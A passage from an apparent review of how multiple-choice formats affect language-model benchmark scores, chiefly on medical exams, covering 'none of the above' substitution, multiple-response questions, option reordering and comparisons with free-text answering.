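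A model that can reject the other three tests will still choose A by elimination, even if it knows nothing about ferritin. The substitution blocks only a looser kind of elimination, in which a model picks the least bad option. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposed that models often do this. On subsets of MMLU and MedMCQA, every model tested except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini consistently failed to choose NOTA.

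Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the substitution to MedQA. They sampled 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that NOTA was correct once the key was removed. NOTA can be wrong when, for example, a stem asks for the best next step, because another option may still be defensible after the best one is removed. Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, writing out their reasoning each time.

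| Model | Original (%) | With NOTA (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2 | 61.8 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 58.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3 | 48.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 | 38.2 |

The first two are reasoning models. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. They take a drop in score to suggest pattern matching.

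### Why a fall need not mean pattern matching

The small sample affects the comparison between models more than the main finding. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, and Llama's to 26. The endpoints of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68, so the intervals seem to come from a slightly different set of questions.

A more serious problem is that rejecting every option is harder than choosing one. The imaginary test-taker from the section on theory never recognises a key but spots each distractor as wrong with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90%, the test-taker will score 86% on ordinary four-option questions. When NOTA is the correct answer, the test-taker must reject all three distractors, which happens 73% of the time. The score falls by 13 points although the test-taker knows just as much medicine and uses it in the same way.

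By the same arithmetic, a test-taker with DeepSeek-R1's original score would fall to about 86%, close to the model's actual 84%. The other five models' scores fell further than this, so their drops need another explanation as well.

One possible explanation is that models avoid NOTA as such. Bedi and colleagues took the method from *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025), which applied it to 13,346 MMLU questions and to a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. On average, the models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues see the difference as a sign that the models had memorised parts of MMLU. That is possible, but the exams also cover different material, and some questions on the private exam seem to have had only three options, which leaves fewer to reject.

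On MMLU, several models scored far below the 25% chance level. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on the English questions, and Leniachat-Gemma-2B, a very small model, fell from 32% to 3%. The small model had started only seven points above chance, so it had little memorised knowledge to lose. It must have been avoiding NOTA or favouring anything that looked like a normal answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues treat scores below chance as evidence of almost pure memorisation, but they also suggest that models learned in training that this option is rarely correct, which would be enough to explain the scores.

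The wording of an option also affects scores. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 mathematical word problems in which the last of five options was always correct. The model scored 17% when that option read "Something else" and 32% when it read "None of the above", although its mathematical ability was presumably the same in both cases.

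A model can also have the opposite bias, which inflates its score. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made the substitution in thousands of five-option questions and gave them to 21 open models. Nearly all of them did much worse. The exception was MediPhi, a small medical model, which rose from 33% to 61% on the Polish version of the final exam for medical graduates but fell from 63% to 20% on the English version. Lasik and colleagues conclude that MediPhi tended to choose the "none" option in Polish, which raised its score because that option was always right.

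### When NOTA is sometimes wrong

A fairer design makes "none of the above" (NOTA) correct in only some of the questions. Raman and colleagues put NOTA in every question. In a benchmark with four options, it replaced the correct answer in a quarter of the questions and a random wrong answer in the rest, so a model that always chose NOTA would score 25%.

They could then measure recall, which is how often the model chose NOTA when it was the right answer, and precision, which is how often its NOTA choices were right. DeepSeek R1 (70B), a smaller model related to the one Bedi and colleagues tested, had a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.85. When the key was present, the model chose NOTA only about 6% of the time.

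These figures show that the model could often tell that the right answer was missing, but that it chose a wrong option in 42% of the cases where it should have rejected them all. Raman and colleagues correctly conclude that the model was not unduly attracted to NOTA, but reluctance to choose NOTA would also produce high precision with low recall. Some of the 42% must be questions that the model could not have answered in any form.

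The researchers say that most reasoning models follow this pattern, but QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, did not. It chose NOTA in 36% of the questions where it was right and 37% of those where it was wrong, so its choice did not help distinguish the two groups. Llama 3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, chose NOTA in 46% and 10%, respectively.

When Raman and colleagues also hid the stem, reasoning models chose NOTA 56% of the time and the other models 30%. NOTA was still the right answer in a quarter of cases. In their traces, the reasoning models often treated the task as a trick question to which NOTA was a likely answer. A model's tendency to choose NOTA therefore depends on the situation as well as the model, and a single NOTA score cannot be corrected for that tendency.

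Models also rank differently when NOTA is an option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.869 between ordinary performance and performance with NOTA, compared with 0.990 when "all of the above" was added. The two changes were not equivalent, because "all of the above" was an extra distractor and never replaced the correct answer.

### Newer models

All six models in the MedQA experiment date from early 2025 or earlier. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, repeated the substitution with four later models on the first 100 questions of the MedQA test set. Accuracy fell from 96% to 94% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 94% to 88% for GPT-5.5, from 96% to 89% for Grok 4.3 and from 92% to 82% for Claude Opus 4.8. On 300 questions, the four models failed to choose NOTA 8% to 16% of the time.

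The drops are much smaller than those reported in 2025, but the test was also easier, because Afrasyab's prompt told the models that one option might say the answer was not listed, and NOTA was always the right choice. However, no clinician removed questions with a second defensible answer, so some of the remaining failures may not be mistakes. Bedi and colleagues had removed almost a third of their questions for this reason. On 200 MedMCQA questions, the failure rate was higher, at 25% to 41%.

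Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, measured how much such a warning helps. They took the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, deleted the correct answer and let the model choose one of the remaining nine options or abstain. The model lost a point for a wrong choice. To separate ignorance from a failure to reject wrong options, they looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly every time in the original format.

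GPT-5 still chose a wrong answer on 10% of these questions when warned that there might be no valid option, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19%. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong answer on 9% with the warning and on 31% when told only about the penalty. Changing the size of the penalty made almost no difference.

This is the best evidence that failing to reject the options is different from not knowing the answer. But Kim and Jung used a multiple-choice test to establish what a model knew, and a model may have solved some of those problems by trying out the options, a method that fails once the correct option is removed. Giving it the same problems in free text would have shown whether it could solve them without options.

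Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, used lists that sometimes lacked the right answer from the start, whereas in the earlier experiments it was removed. Each of the 70 patient descriptions came with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses that AI systems had suggested. In 18 cases none of the suggestions was right. The team added "None of the above" to every list and asked for the most likely diagnosis.

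GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had scored 99.4% on Spanish exam questions in the same speciality, never rejected the list of answers in the 18 cases where the right diagnosis was missing. The smaller GPT-6 Luna rejected it in 4 of those cases. A model called Laya rejected it in 9, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was listed.

The sample of eighteen cases is small, and asking for the "most likely" diagnosis encourages a model to pick the best available option. The cases were also hard: GPT-6 Sol found the right diagnosis in only 77% of the lists that contained it, and a model that cannot identify the diagnosis cannot detect that it is missing. Still, a current model accepted the list every time, and the test is much closer to a doctor's position than a MedQA question with the correct answer deleted, because the candidates are plausible and there is no warning that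 the list may be incomplete.

### Questions with several correct options

Another way to stop a model from comparing options is to make it judge each one separately. Lasik and colleagues did this with a question type common in Polish exams. One example lists three statements about chemotherapy, the first two of them true, and offers five combinations, such as "1, 2" and "2 only". As in the Swiss law exam, a test-taker can find the right combination without judging every statement. Lasik and colleagues removed the combinations, so the model must list every true statement and no others.

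In a similar change, they deleted options such as "answers A and B are correct" and asked for all the correct answers. The table gives two models' results on the English version of the graduates' exam, with the NOTA substitution for comparison. Each row uses a different set of questions.

| Change | Qwen3.5-122B: original → changed (%) | Llama 3.3 70B: original → changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| List all true statements | 83.5 → 63.0 | 77.2 → 48.6 |
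| Choose all correct answers | 82.1 → 51.2 | 69.8 → 58.0 |
| Key replaced with NOTA | 89.0 → 57.0 | 82.6 → 14.1 |

Llama identified every correct answer in more than half of the questions in the second row, yet it chose NOTA in only 14% of those in the third, below the 20% expected from guessing. This looks more like avoidance of NOTA than an inability to judge options. The same model had reached 43% with NOTA on MedQA, where it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Lasik and colleagues usually restricted the output to the answer itself, which probably explains part of the low scores in all three rows.

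The Virology Capabilities Test uses the multiple-response format throughout. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets the mark only if its answer matches the key exactly. In the ferritin version, a model might see these four:

- Ferritin stores iron.
- Ferritin carries oxygen in the blood.
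- Inflammation can raise ferritin levels.
- A low ferritin level suggests that iron stores have run down.

The correct answer is the first, third and fourth statements. Knowing that the second is false doesn't help a model judge the others, because any number of statements may be true. Tossing a coin for each statement would give the right answer to a four-statement question once in 16 attempts, and to a ten-statement question once in 1,024. Guessing and elimination therefore help very little. The model can still rely on recognition, because it only has to judge statements that somebody else has written.

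Scores in this format look low compared with ordinary multiple-choice scores. Beam reached 52.1%, and the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 each reached 50.5%. This is partly because scoring is all-or-nothing, as in the verification test on MMLU-Pro. To get half of the questions right, a model would have to judge 84% of statements correctly if each question had four statements, and 93% if each had ten.

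*Error Direction of Large Language Models on Medical Multiple-Response Questions* (Ran, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the figures to check this arithmetic. It tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on questions from the Chinese entrance exam for postgraduate clinical medicine. The models scored 96.8% on 1,344 questions with one correct option and 84.2% on 300 questions with several.

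Those 300 questions had four options each, and the models misjudged 4.5% of the options. Four independent judgements with that error rate would all be right 83% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed score. The scoring rule alone could therefore explain the fall of more than 12 points.

The models accepted 6.7% of the wrong options and left out 3.6% of the correct ones. This tendency to accept false options more often than they reject true ones would also make them less likely to choose NOTA.

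Ordinary scoring does not detect such errors. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked four open models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option in Spanish exam questions. The share of correct answers that came with a faulty reason for rejecting a distractor ranged from 13% (Gemma-3-27B) to 38% (Qwen3-8B). The true rates are probably lower, because the model that graded the reasons sometimes misread those for negatively worded options.

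### Reordering the options

A milder change is to reorder the options. This can show whether a model prefers a certain letter or position, or has memorised that the answer to a question is C. As in the WMDP-Bio audit, the model can still eliminate options and use cues in the wording.

Position bias was a problem in older and smaller models, such as the Llama model that answered "A" to 92% of the Ukrainian questions. It has little effect on the scores of recent leading models. When Afrasyab shuffled the options of 100 MedQA questions, three models' scores changed by a point or less, and GPT-5.5's rose by four. On 300 questions, no model's score changed by more than 0.7 points.

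The prompt can also introduce bias. An earlier study of the Polish exams ended its instructions with a sample answer, "Correct answer is B", and Lasik and colleagues found that models were biased towards whichever letter the sample contained. When they removed the sample and restricted the models to valid answers, the average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 17% to 56%. Bias cannot explain the whole increase, because with the old prompt the model scored under 3% on the English exams, where answering "B" every time should have earned about 20%. The grading program had probably failed to parse most of its answers.

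### Which changes block elimination

Changing the distractors can make elimination easier or harder, depending on what other information the model has. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) replaced the distractors in questions about medical images with irrelevant options from other questions. Models did better when they had the image, because irrelevant options are easy to reject, but GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20%, the chance level for five options. The original distractors had evidently been helping it find the correct answer. Because the same edit can make elimination easier or remove a cue, a change in score does not identify the method a model was using.

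The changes differ in what they leave a model to work with:

| Change | Can elimination still find the answer? | What else the change does |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the options | Yes | Removes any benefit from a preferred or memorised letter |
| Replacing the key with NOTA | Only if the model rejects every distractor | Prevents recognition of the key, and penalises models that avoid NOTA |
| Asking for all correct options | No | Makes one misjudged option cost the whole mark |

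Only the last of these changes prevents elimination completely, and it also makes the question harder. The added difficulty can be estimated from the error rate per option, as with the Chinese exam, whereas the difficulty NOTA adds depends on how readily the model chooses that phrase. A high NOTA score is still informative if NOTA is sometimes the wrong answer, because the model must then have either identified the right answer or correctly rejected every other option. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge, settled for the least bad option or tends to avoid NOTA.

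## Comparisons of the same questions with and without options

When a model answers the same questions with and without options, the difference between its two scores measures how much the options helped, as long as nothing else changed. But the instructions and the grading usually change too, and some questions have no clear answer without their options.

### Twelve models on 2,576 medical questions

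Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models every question from their MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets sets twice, once with four options and once with none. They left out PubMedQA because hiding the words "yes", "no" and "maybe" does not change the choice a model has to make.

The table gives the average scores. The last column shows how much of each drop in score remains after subtracting the points that blind guessing would have earned on the questions the models missed in free text.

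| Benchmark | Questions | With options (%) | Without options (%) | Fall (points) | Fall beyond guessing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 88.0 | 59.3 | 28.7 | 18.5 |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 76.3 | 40.7 | 35.6 | 20.8 |
| MedBullets | 303 | 78.0 | 49.6 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| All three | 2,576 | 82.3 | 50.9 | 31.3 | 19.1 |

Every model did worse without options. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least, at 23.9 points. Google's medical models, MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. On MedBullets, however, MedGemma 4B lost only 28.4 points, the average for that benchmark, while two general-purpose models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each lost about 35.

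Nananukul and Kejriwal also compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger models scored an average of 10.1 points higher with options and 13.4 points higher without them, and the gap was wider without options in all six pairs. They conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are.

However, their supplement shows that the gap widens in percentage points but not in odds (right answers per wrong one). GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, led the smaller GPT-OSS 20B by 12 points with options and 16 without, but its odds of being right were 2.6 times those of GPT-OSS 20B with options and only 1.9 times without. Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap in points. A hospital choosing between the two models would probably care more about the points, because they show how many extra mistakes the smaller one makes.

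### People and models on the same questions

*It is Too Many Options* (Singh, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on FreeMedQA, a set of free-text medical questions paired with multiple-choice versions. Without the options, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored an average of 39.4 points lower, while people scored 22.3 points lower.

The human figure is close to the 21 points that students lost in the study of 20 British medical schools. The models' larger loss suggests that they depended more on the options than people did. But the loss also depends on the starting score, since a group that scores lower with options has fewer points to lose. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and some later models have lost only about 20 points on other medical questions.

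Singh and colleagues also hid more and more of each stem to test how well models could do without it. With the whole stem hidden, the models' free-text scores were close to zero, but their multiple-choice scores were still 6.7 points above chance on average. GPT-4o chose the correct option 37.3% of the time.

When the stem is fully hidden, this is an options-only test. Its 6.7 points are far less than the 39.4 points the models lost, so cues that work without the stem probably explain only a small part of the drop. The options are far more useful to a model that can also read the stem. For example, a model that reads that the patient has chest pain has a reason to reject a drug for gout.

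### Diagnosis without a list of diseases

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested seven models on 1,035 diagnosis questions. They gave the details of each case over several turns of a conversation and asked for the diagnosis at the end. Average accuracy was 76.9% with answer options and 57.0% without them.

The cases came from three familiar benchmarks and two dermatology sets, one taken from public teaching materials and the other written by dermatologists for an earlier study.

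| Source | Cases | With options (%) | Without options (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 174 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 14.1 |
| MedQA | 600 | 73.7 | 55.8 | 17.9 |
| MedBullets | 62 | 63.1 | 39.3 | 23.8 |
| Dermatologists' cases | 99 | 86.9 | 62.2 | 24.7 |
| Public dermatology cases | 100 | 79.7 | 44.3 | 35.4 |

All seven models did worse without options on all five sources. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, fell furthest, from 79% to 25% on the public dermatology cases. GPT-5-mini chose the right disease in all of the dermatologists' cases when given options, but named it in only 84.8% of them without a list. The falls in dermatology may be large because many skin diseases have similar written descriptions, so a list of four options helps a great deal.

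The grading could have distorted these results in either direction. A program first compared each free-text diagnosis with the hidden options, and GPT-5-mini judged those that the program could not match. A diagnosis that matched none of the options counted as wrong even if it was clinically reasonable, which would make the fall look too large. But GPT-5-mini may also have accepted wrong answers, which would make the fall look too small. Two physicians confirmed only about two thirds of the GPT-5-mini matches they reviewed. Those matches had raised the average free-text score from 35% to 57%. If a third of the increase was undeserved, the true score would be about 50% and the fall about 27 points.

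Fang and colleagues also tried naming two diagnoses while keeping the free-text format. After a model had answered, they told it that clinicians had suggested two diseases, one of them correct, and asked it to reconsider. GPT-5-mini got 82.9% of cases right with the suggestions, compared with 72.9% without them. Med42-8B, a medical model, got 66.1% right, compared with 46.2%.

The researchers plausibly suggest that recognising a correct answer is easier than producing it, but luck could explain these gains. If each model had kept all its correct answers and guessed at random between the two diseases in the other cases, GPT-5-mini would have scored about 86% and Med42-8B about 73%.

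### How much the models could reason

*Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) provides a third medical comparison, although its main subject is how mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion affects a model's answers to MedQA questions. On the unaltered cases, GPT-5.1 scored 89.2% with options and 69.3% without, and Qwen3-30B scored 73.4% with options and 50.5% without.

Several models appear in more than one of these studies, and the same model can lose very different amounts of accuracy from one study to another. All the figures in the table are for MedQA, although each team used its own selection of questions.

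| Model | Study | With options (%) | Without options (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | Nananukul and Kejriwal | 92.0 | 56.1 | 35.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | Fang and colleagues | 75.3 | 64.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nananukul and Kejriwal | 67.5 | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Testoni and Calixto | 57.6 | 37.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Nananukul and Kejriwal | 85.3 | 62.0 | 23.3 |
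| GPT-OSS 20B | Fang and colleagues | 85.8 | 58.3 | 27.5 |

The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Nananukul and Kejriwal let the models work through each multiple-choice question step by step. Fang and colleagues allowed no explanation for multiple-choice answers but a brief one for free-text answers. Testoni and Calixto asked for only the letter of the chosen option. MedGemma 27B and Llama 3.1 8B scored much higher on multiple-choice questions when they could write out their reasoning first. GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, could reason before answering even when its reply had to be short, and its multiple-choice score was almost the same in both studies.

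Nananukul and Kejriwal's models also seem to have reasoned much less when answering in free text. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per multiple-choice question, but fewer than 180 per free-text question. Both counts include the prompt, and the questions averaged 82 words, so the model could have written little more than its answer in free text.

The three models with the largest falls, the two MedGemmas and Qwen 3.5 9B, also cut their token use the most, by about 90%. The other nine used between 25% and 77% fewer tokens. Some reduction is normal, since Chandak and colleagues found that every model they tested wrote more when it had options to discuss. The multiple-choice totals also include PubMedQA's long abstracts. But neither is likely to account for a tenfold difference.

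This weakens the claim that medical training makes models depend on the options. The MedGemma models may have done badly in free text because they answered without reasoning through the case. When Fang and colleagues allowed more explanation in free text than in multiple choice, the pattern reversed, with the four medical models losing an average of 15 points on the MedQA cases and the three general-purpose models losing 21.

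But unequal reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole fall. When Nananukul and Kejriwal switched off Qwen 3.5 9B's reasoning mode, its multiple-choice score fell by only about three points, though reasoning may help it more without options.

### Questions that depend on their options

A model can also lose marks in free text because removing the options makes the question too vague. Suppose a stem describes a 60-year-old man with iron-deficiency anaemia and asks what his doctor should do next. The key is a colonoscopy, to look for bleeding in the bowel. A model that recommends iron tablets has given reasonable advice, but a grader comparing its answer with the key will mark it wrong. With options, the model would have seen that iron tablets were not on the list.

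The options also show how specific an answer has to be. In one of Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions, a model answered that the cause was DNA damage, while the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. The judge accepted the answer, but the veterinarian who reviewed its verdicts considered it borderline.

The medical studies dealt with such questions in different ways. Nananukul and Kejriwal report no filter for them. They mention testing a more lenient grading rubric but do not report how it changed the scores, so readers cannot tell how many of the rejected answers were defensible. Fang and colleagues used only questions that ask for a diagnosis, which usually have one best answer. Testoni and Calixto had GPT-5-mini reword each question to make sense without options, then reviewed the reworded questions by hand.

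The results seem to depend heavily on the choice of questions. In free text, GPT-OSS 20B correctly answered 34.5% of Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedMCQA questions and 70.5% of the diagnosis questions that Fang and colleagues took from the same benchmark. With options, it scored 68.8% and 93.6%, so its accuracy was 34 points lower in free text on the first set and 23 points lower on the second.

An older test of GPT-4 on questions for the UK medical licensing exam also suggests that removing the options lowers accuracy more on some kinds of question than on others. According to *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0’s Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, the model did worse overall without options. Its accuracy differed significantly between stages of a patient's care, but only in free text. The model may have been weaker at some stages, or the questions about those stages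 may have been vaguer.

Chandak and colleagues filtered their questions most thoroughly. For MMLU-Pro, they had DeepSeek V3 rate from 1 to 10 how well each question could be answered without its options. About 5,500 of the 12,000 questions scored 8 or more. They then sampled 800 of these across subjects, and two of the researchers independently judged whether each question was specific enough and had only one correct answer. Of the 800, 493 passed both judgements. If that sample was typical, only about 28% of MMLU-Pro can be used as free-text questions without rewriting.

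GPQA-Diamond needed less filtering, with 126 of its 198 questions passing. Filtering also changes what a benchmark measures, because questions with numerical answers are more likely to pass. The filtered MMLU-Pro has significantly fewer questions about law, psychology and history.

No one has filtered Nananukul and Kejriwal's questions in this way, but a rough calculation shows how much vague stems could matter. Suppose that 29% of the 2,576 questions were too ambiguous without options, the share that physicians set aside in the NBME trial, and that the models matched the key on a quarter of those. The models would then have needed to answer about 61% of the clear questions correctly to average 50.9% overall. If their multiple-choice score was the same on both kinds of question, removing the options would have lowered their score on the clear ones by about 21 points instead of 31.

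That would be close to the 20 points in the *ROUNDS* average and the 20 to 23 points that Testoni and Calixto's three models lost. The agreement could be a coincidence, since both assumptions are guesses and the studies differed in how much they let the models reason. Even if the models matched the key on none of the ambiguous questions, they would still have lost about 11 points on the clear ones.

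Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy on 126 filtered GPQA-Diamond questions also dropped by more than 20% across models when the options were removed. The best of those 2025 models scored 60% in free text.

Mathematics gives even cleaner evidence, because a program can check the answers. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on hard problems from the MATH benchmark, with and without options. Agreement between the two formats was only 0.26 on Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right with options and wrong without them. Results may differ for medical questions, partly because a model can often check a numerical option in a mathematics problem by substituting it into the problem.

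### Changes in ranking

A lower score matters less to someone choosing a model if every model's score falls by the same amount. In the earlier experiments on cues, rankings changed little after researchers made the cues useless or removed questions that contained shortcuts. Removing all the options changes rankings more.

Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models with and without answer options, on the questions that had passed their filter. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher without options. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers point out that companies optimise commercial models for conversation, while people often judge open models by their multiple-choice scores. This could explain the pattern, but they did not test it.

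They also argue that vague questions need not be filtered out for a ranking, because they can be treated as noise. Their own results cast some doubt on this. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B also dropped considerably on the unfiltered MMLU-Pro, but not on the filtered questions. The vague questions may have penalised some models more than others, but the filtered set also has a different mix of subjects, which could produce the same result.

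In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, the top four models kept their order, while MedGemma 27B dropped from fifth place to eighth and GPT-OSS 20B rose from tenth to seventh. MedGemma 27B was one of the models that wrote very little in free text, so its lower rank may reflect the instructions more than its medical knowledge.

### How much elimination and recognition explain

The average fall of 31 points overstates what elimination and recognition contribute, because it also includes the effects of lucky guesses, vague questions and unequal reasoning. The fairest comparisons for estimating this contribution test GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS 20B on Fang and colleagues' MedQA cases, and GPT-5.1 on Testoni and Calixto's. The researchers had chosen or reworded these questions so that most should make sense without options, and the multiple-choice instructions did not allow the models more explanation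 than the free-text instructions did.

These three models lost 19, 28 and 20 points respectively. Blind guessing on the questions they missed in free text would account for 6 to 10 of those points. If they could use cues in the options as effectively as GPT-4o did when the stem was hidden, cues would account for another 3 to 5. The remaining 8 to 12 points, roughly half of each loss, would come from elimination and recognition together.

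This estimate is rough. Newer models may be better than GPT-4o at finding cues, and some of the remaining points must come from options that clarified a question. But if the judge in *ROUNDS* marked too many answers correct, the true drops for GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS 20B were larger.

The earlier estimate that models choose the correct option on 64% of the questions they cannot answer in free text is better supported. The same calculation gives 65% to 78% for these three models. Options therefore seem to help strong models just as much on each question they would otherwise miss, but the models miss fewer questions when the questions are clearer.

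## Studies of how models reason when options are in view

The 64% figure estimates how often options enable a model to answer a question it could not have answered without them, but it doesn't measure how the model uses the options. Researchers have studied this by changing when a model first sees them, reading the reasoning it writes while they are in view, and asking it to eliminate the wrong ones.

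### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

Raman and colleagues, who devised the exploitation formula, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, ranging from MedMCQA to competition mathematics. They varied when the options appeared. A simple dose calculation shows what a model would see in each condition:

- Question only: "A patient weighs 68 kg and needs 1.5 mg of a drug per kilogram. What is the dose in mg? Please reason step by step."
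- Options first: "A patient weighs 68 kg and needs 1.5 mg of a drug per kilogram. What is the dose in mg? (A) 45 (B) 102 (C) 136 (D) 150. Please reason step by step."
- Reasoning first: the question-only prompt and then, after the model has finished reasoning, "(A) 45 (B) 102 (C) 136 (D) 150. Write only a single letter."
- Options only: "(A) 45 (B) 102 (C) 136 (D) 150. Please reason step by step."

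Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when given the options first than when given only the question. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because its free-text score was already so high that it could gain less than 23 points.

Options may improve scores by letting models correct small errors. For example, a model that mistakenly calculates 100 mg can choose 102 mg if that is the nearest option. Raman and colleagues took the questions that a model got right when it saw the options first but wrong without them, and checked whether it had picked the option nearest to its original answer. Reasoning models had done so in only about 23% of cases, so they must usually have got more out of the options than a correction to their arithmetic, though the test does not show what. For some smaller models without reasoning training, choosing the nearest option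 explained most of the gain (86% for Gemma 3 12B).

Strict grading may have slightly widened the gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores. A program marked the free-text answers, so Raman and colleagues could use only questions whose answers it could check, such as numbers and formulas. If the stored answer was 0.67, a model that wrote 0.667 got no credit, though it could easily have chosen 0.67 from a list. Such rounding differences would show up as picking the nearest option, so they can't explain most of what reasoning models gained from seeing the options.

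Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is still a good proxy for "downstream performance" if models reason only before they see the options. They measured that performance by free-text scores on the same questions, so the conclusion is about test formats rather than practical work.

They also compared the two orders directly. They subtracted each model's options-only score from its options-first score, and the score expected by chance from its reasoning-first score. They favored the reasoning-first condition by counting a question as correct if the model got it right either in free text or when it chose a letter afterwards. All but one of the models still did better with options first.

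Most reasoning models could not be included in this comparison because they start reasoning again as soon as the options appear. With that second round of reasoning, and the same generous counting, they scored even higher than when they saw the options first. The Qwen3 models were the exception, since their reasoning can be switched off for the second step. They gained more from seeing the options early than any of the non-reasoning models did. For other reasoning models, holding the options back until the end does little to prevent them from using the options in their reasoning.

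A separate matching step avoids the problem. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had models reason and write an answer without seeing the options, then had a language model match that answer to one of the options. The table gives the results for three of their four models on 1,140 MMLU questions.

| Model | Immediate choice (%) | Reasoning with options in view (%) | Reasoning first, then matching (%) | Difference between the last two (points) |
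|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 75.3 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1 | 65.6 | 59.6 | 6.0 |

These differences are much smaller than 30 to 40 points, but the figures are not directly comparable because the options never appear in Raman and colleagues' question-only condition, whereas here they appear at the matching step. Much of the benefit of having options seems to remain even when they are shown late, because the matcher can still correct a near miss or choose the least unlikely option. The differences may even be too large, since Hanna and Feng sampled MMLU at random and 78 of their questions had options such as "all of the above", which no model could anticipate.

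Hiding the options at first also made answers more consistent. When GPT-4.1 mini chose a letter immediately, its answer changed with the order of the options on 20% of questions. When it reasoned first, this fell to about 11%.

### Harder options in MMLU-Pro

Reasoning models were also better at choosing answers from the options alone. When Raman and colleagues showed models only the options, the weakest reasoning model scored higher than the strongest non-reasoning model. Qwen3 32B scored highest, at 13 points above chance.

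To compare MMLU-Pro with MMLU, Raman and colleagues corrected the options-only scores for guessing, so that 0% meant chance and 100% meant a perfect score. Nearly all the non-reasoning models scored lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but they still typically reached 5% to 10%, which corresponds to a raw score of 14.5% to 19% on ten-option questions. The two Mistral models scored higher on MMLU-Pro.

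Reasoning models also usually exploited MMLU-Pro's options less successfully than MMLU's. But they still did so more successfully than non-reasoning models exploited MMLU's options, so the extra distractors reduced exploitation by less than using a reasoning model increased it.

The trained classifier described earlier gave the opposite result, doing better on MMLU-Pro's options than on MMLU's. Both findings can be true if a prompted model has to detect cues without training, while a classifier learns from training which patterns recur, such as the style of machine-written distractors. In that case, having ten options may leave the cues in place but make them harder to detect for a model that has not been trained to find them.

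### What models write when they see only the options

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger read the reasoning that models write in options-only tests. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, they gave twelve models 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question stems. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the stem was present, but in only 15 when it was missing. GPT-5 had the highest options-only score on ARC, at 55.7%.

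They then examined 180 options-only traces on ARC questions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B. Half of the traces led to correct answers. One researcher labelled the reasoning with five strategies, and a trace could contain several. A second researcher labelled 20 traces independently and agreed on 93% of the labels.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Living things need energy to survive, so that option is true in any context |
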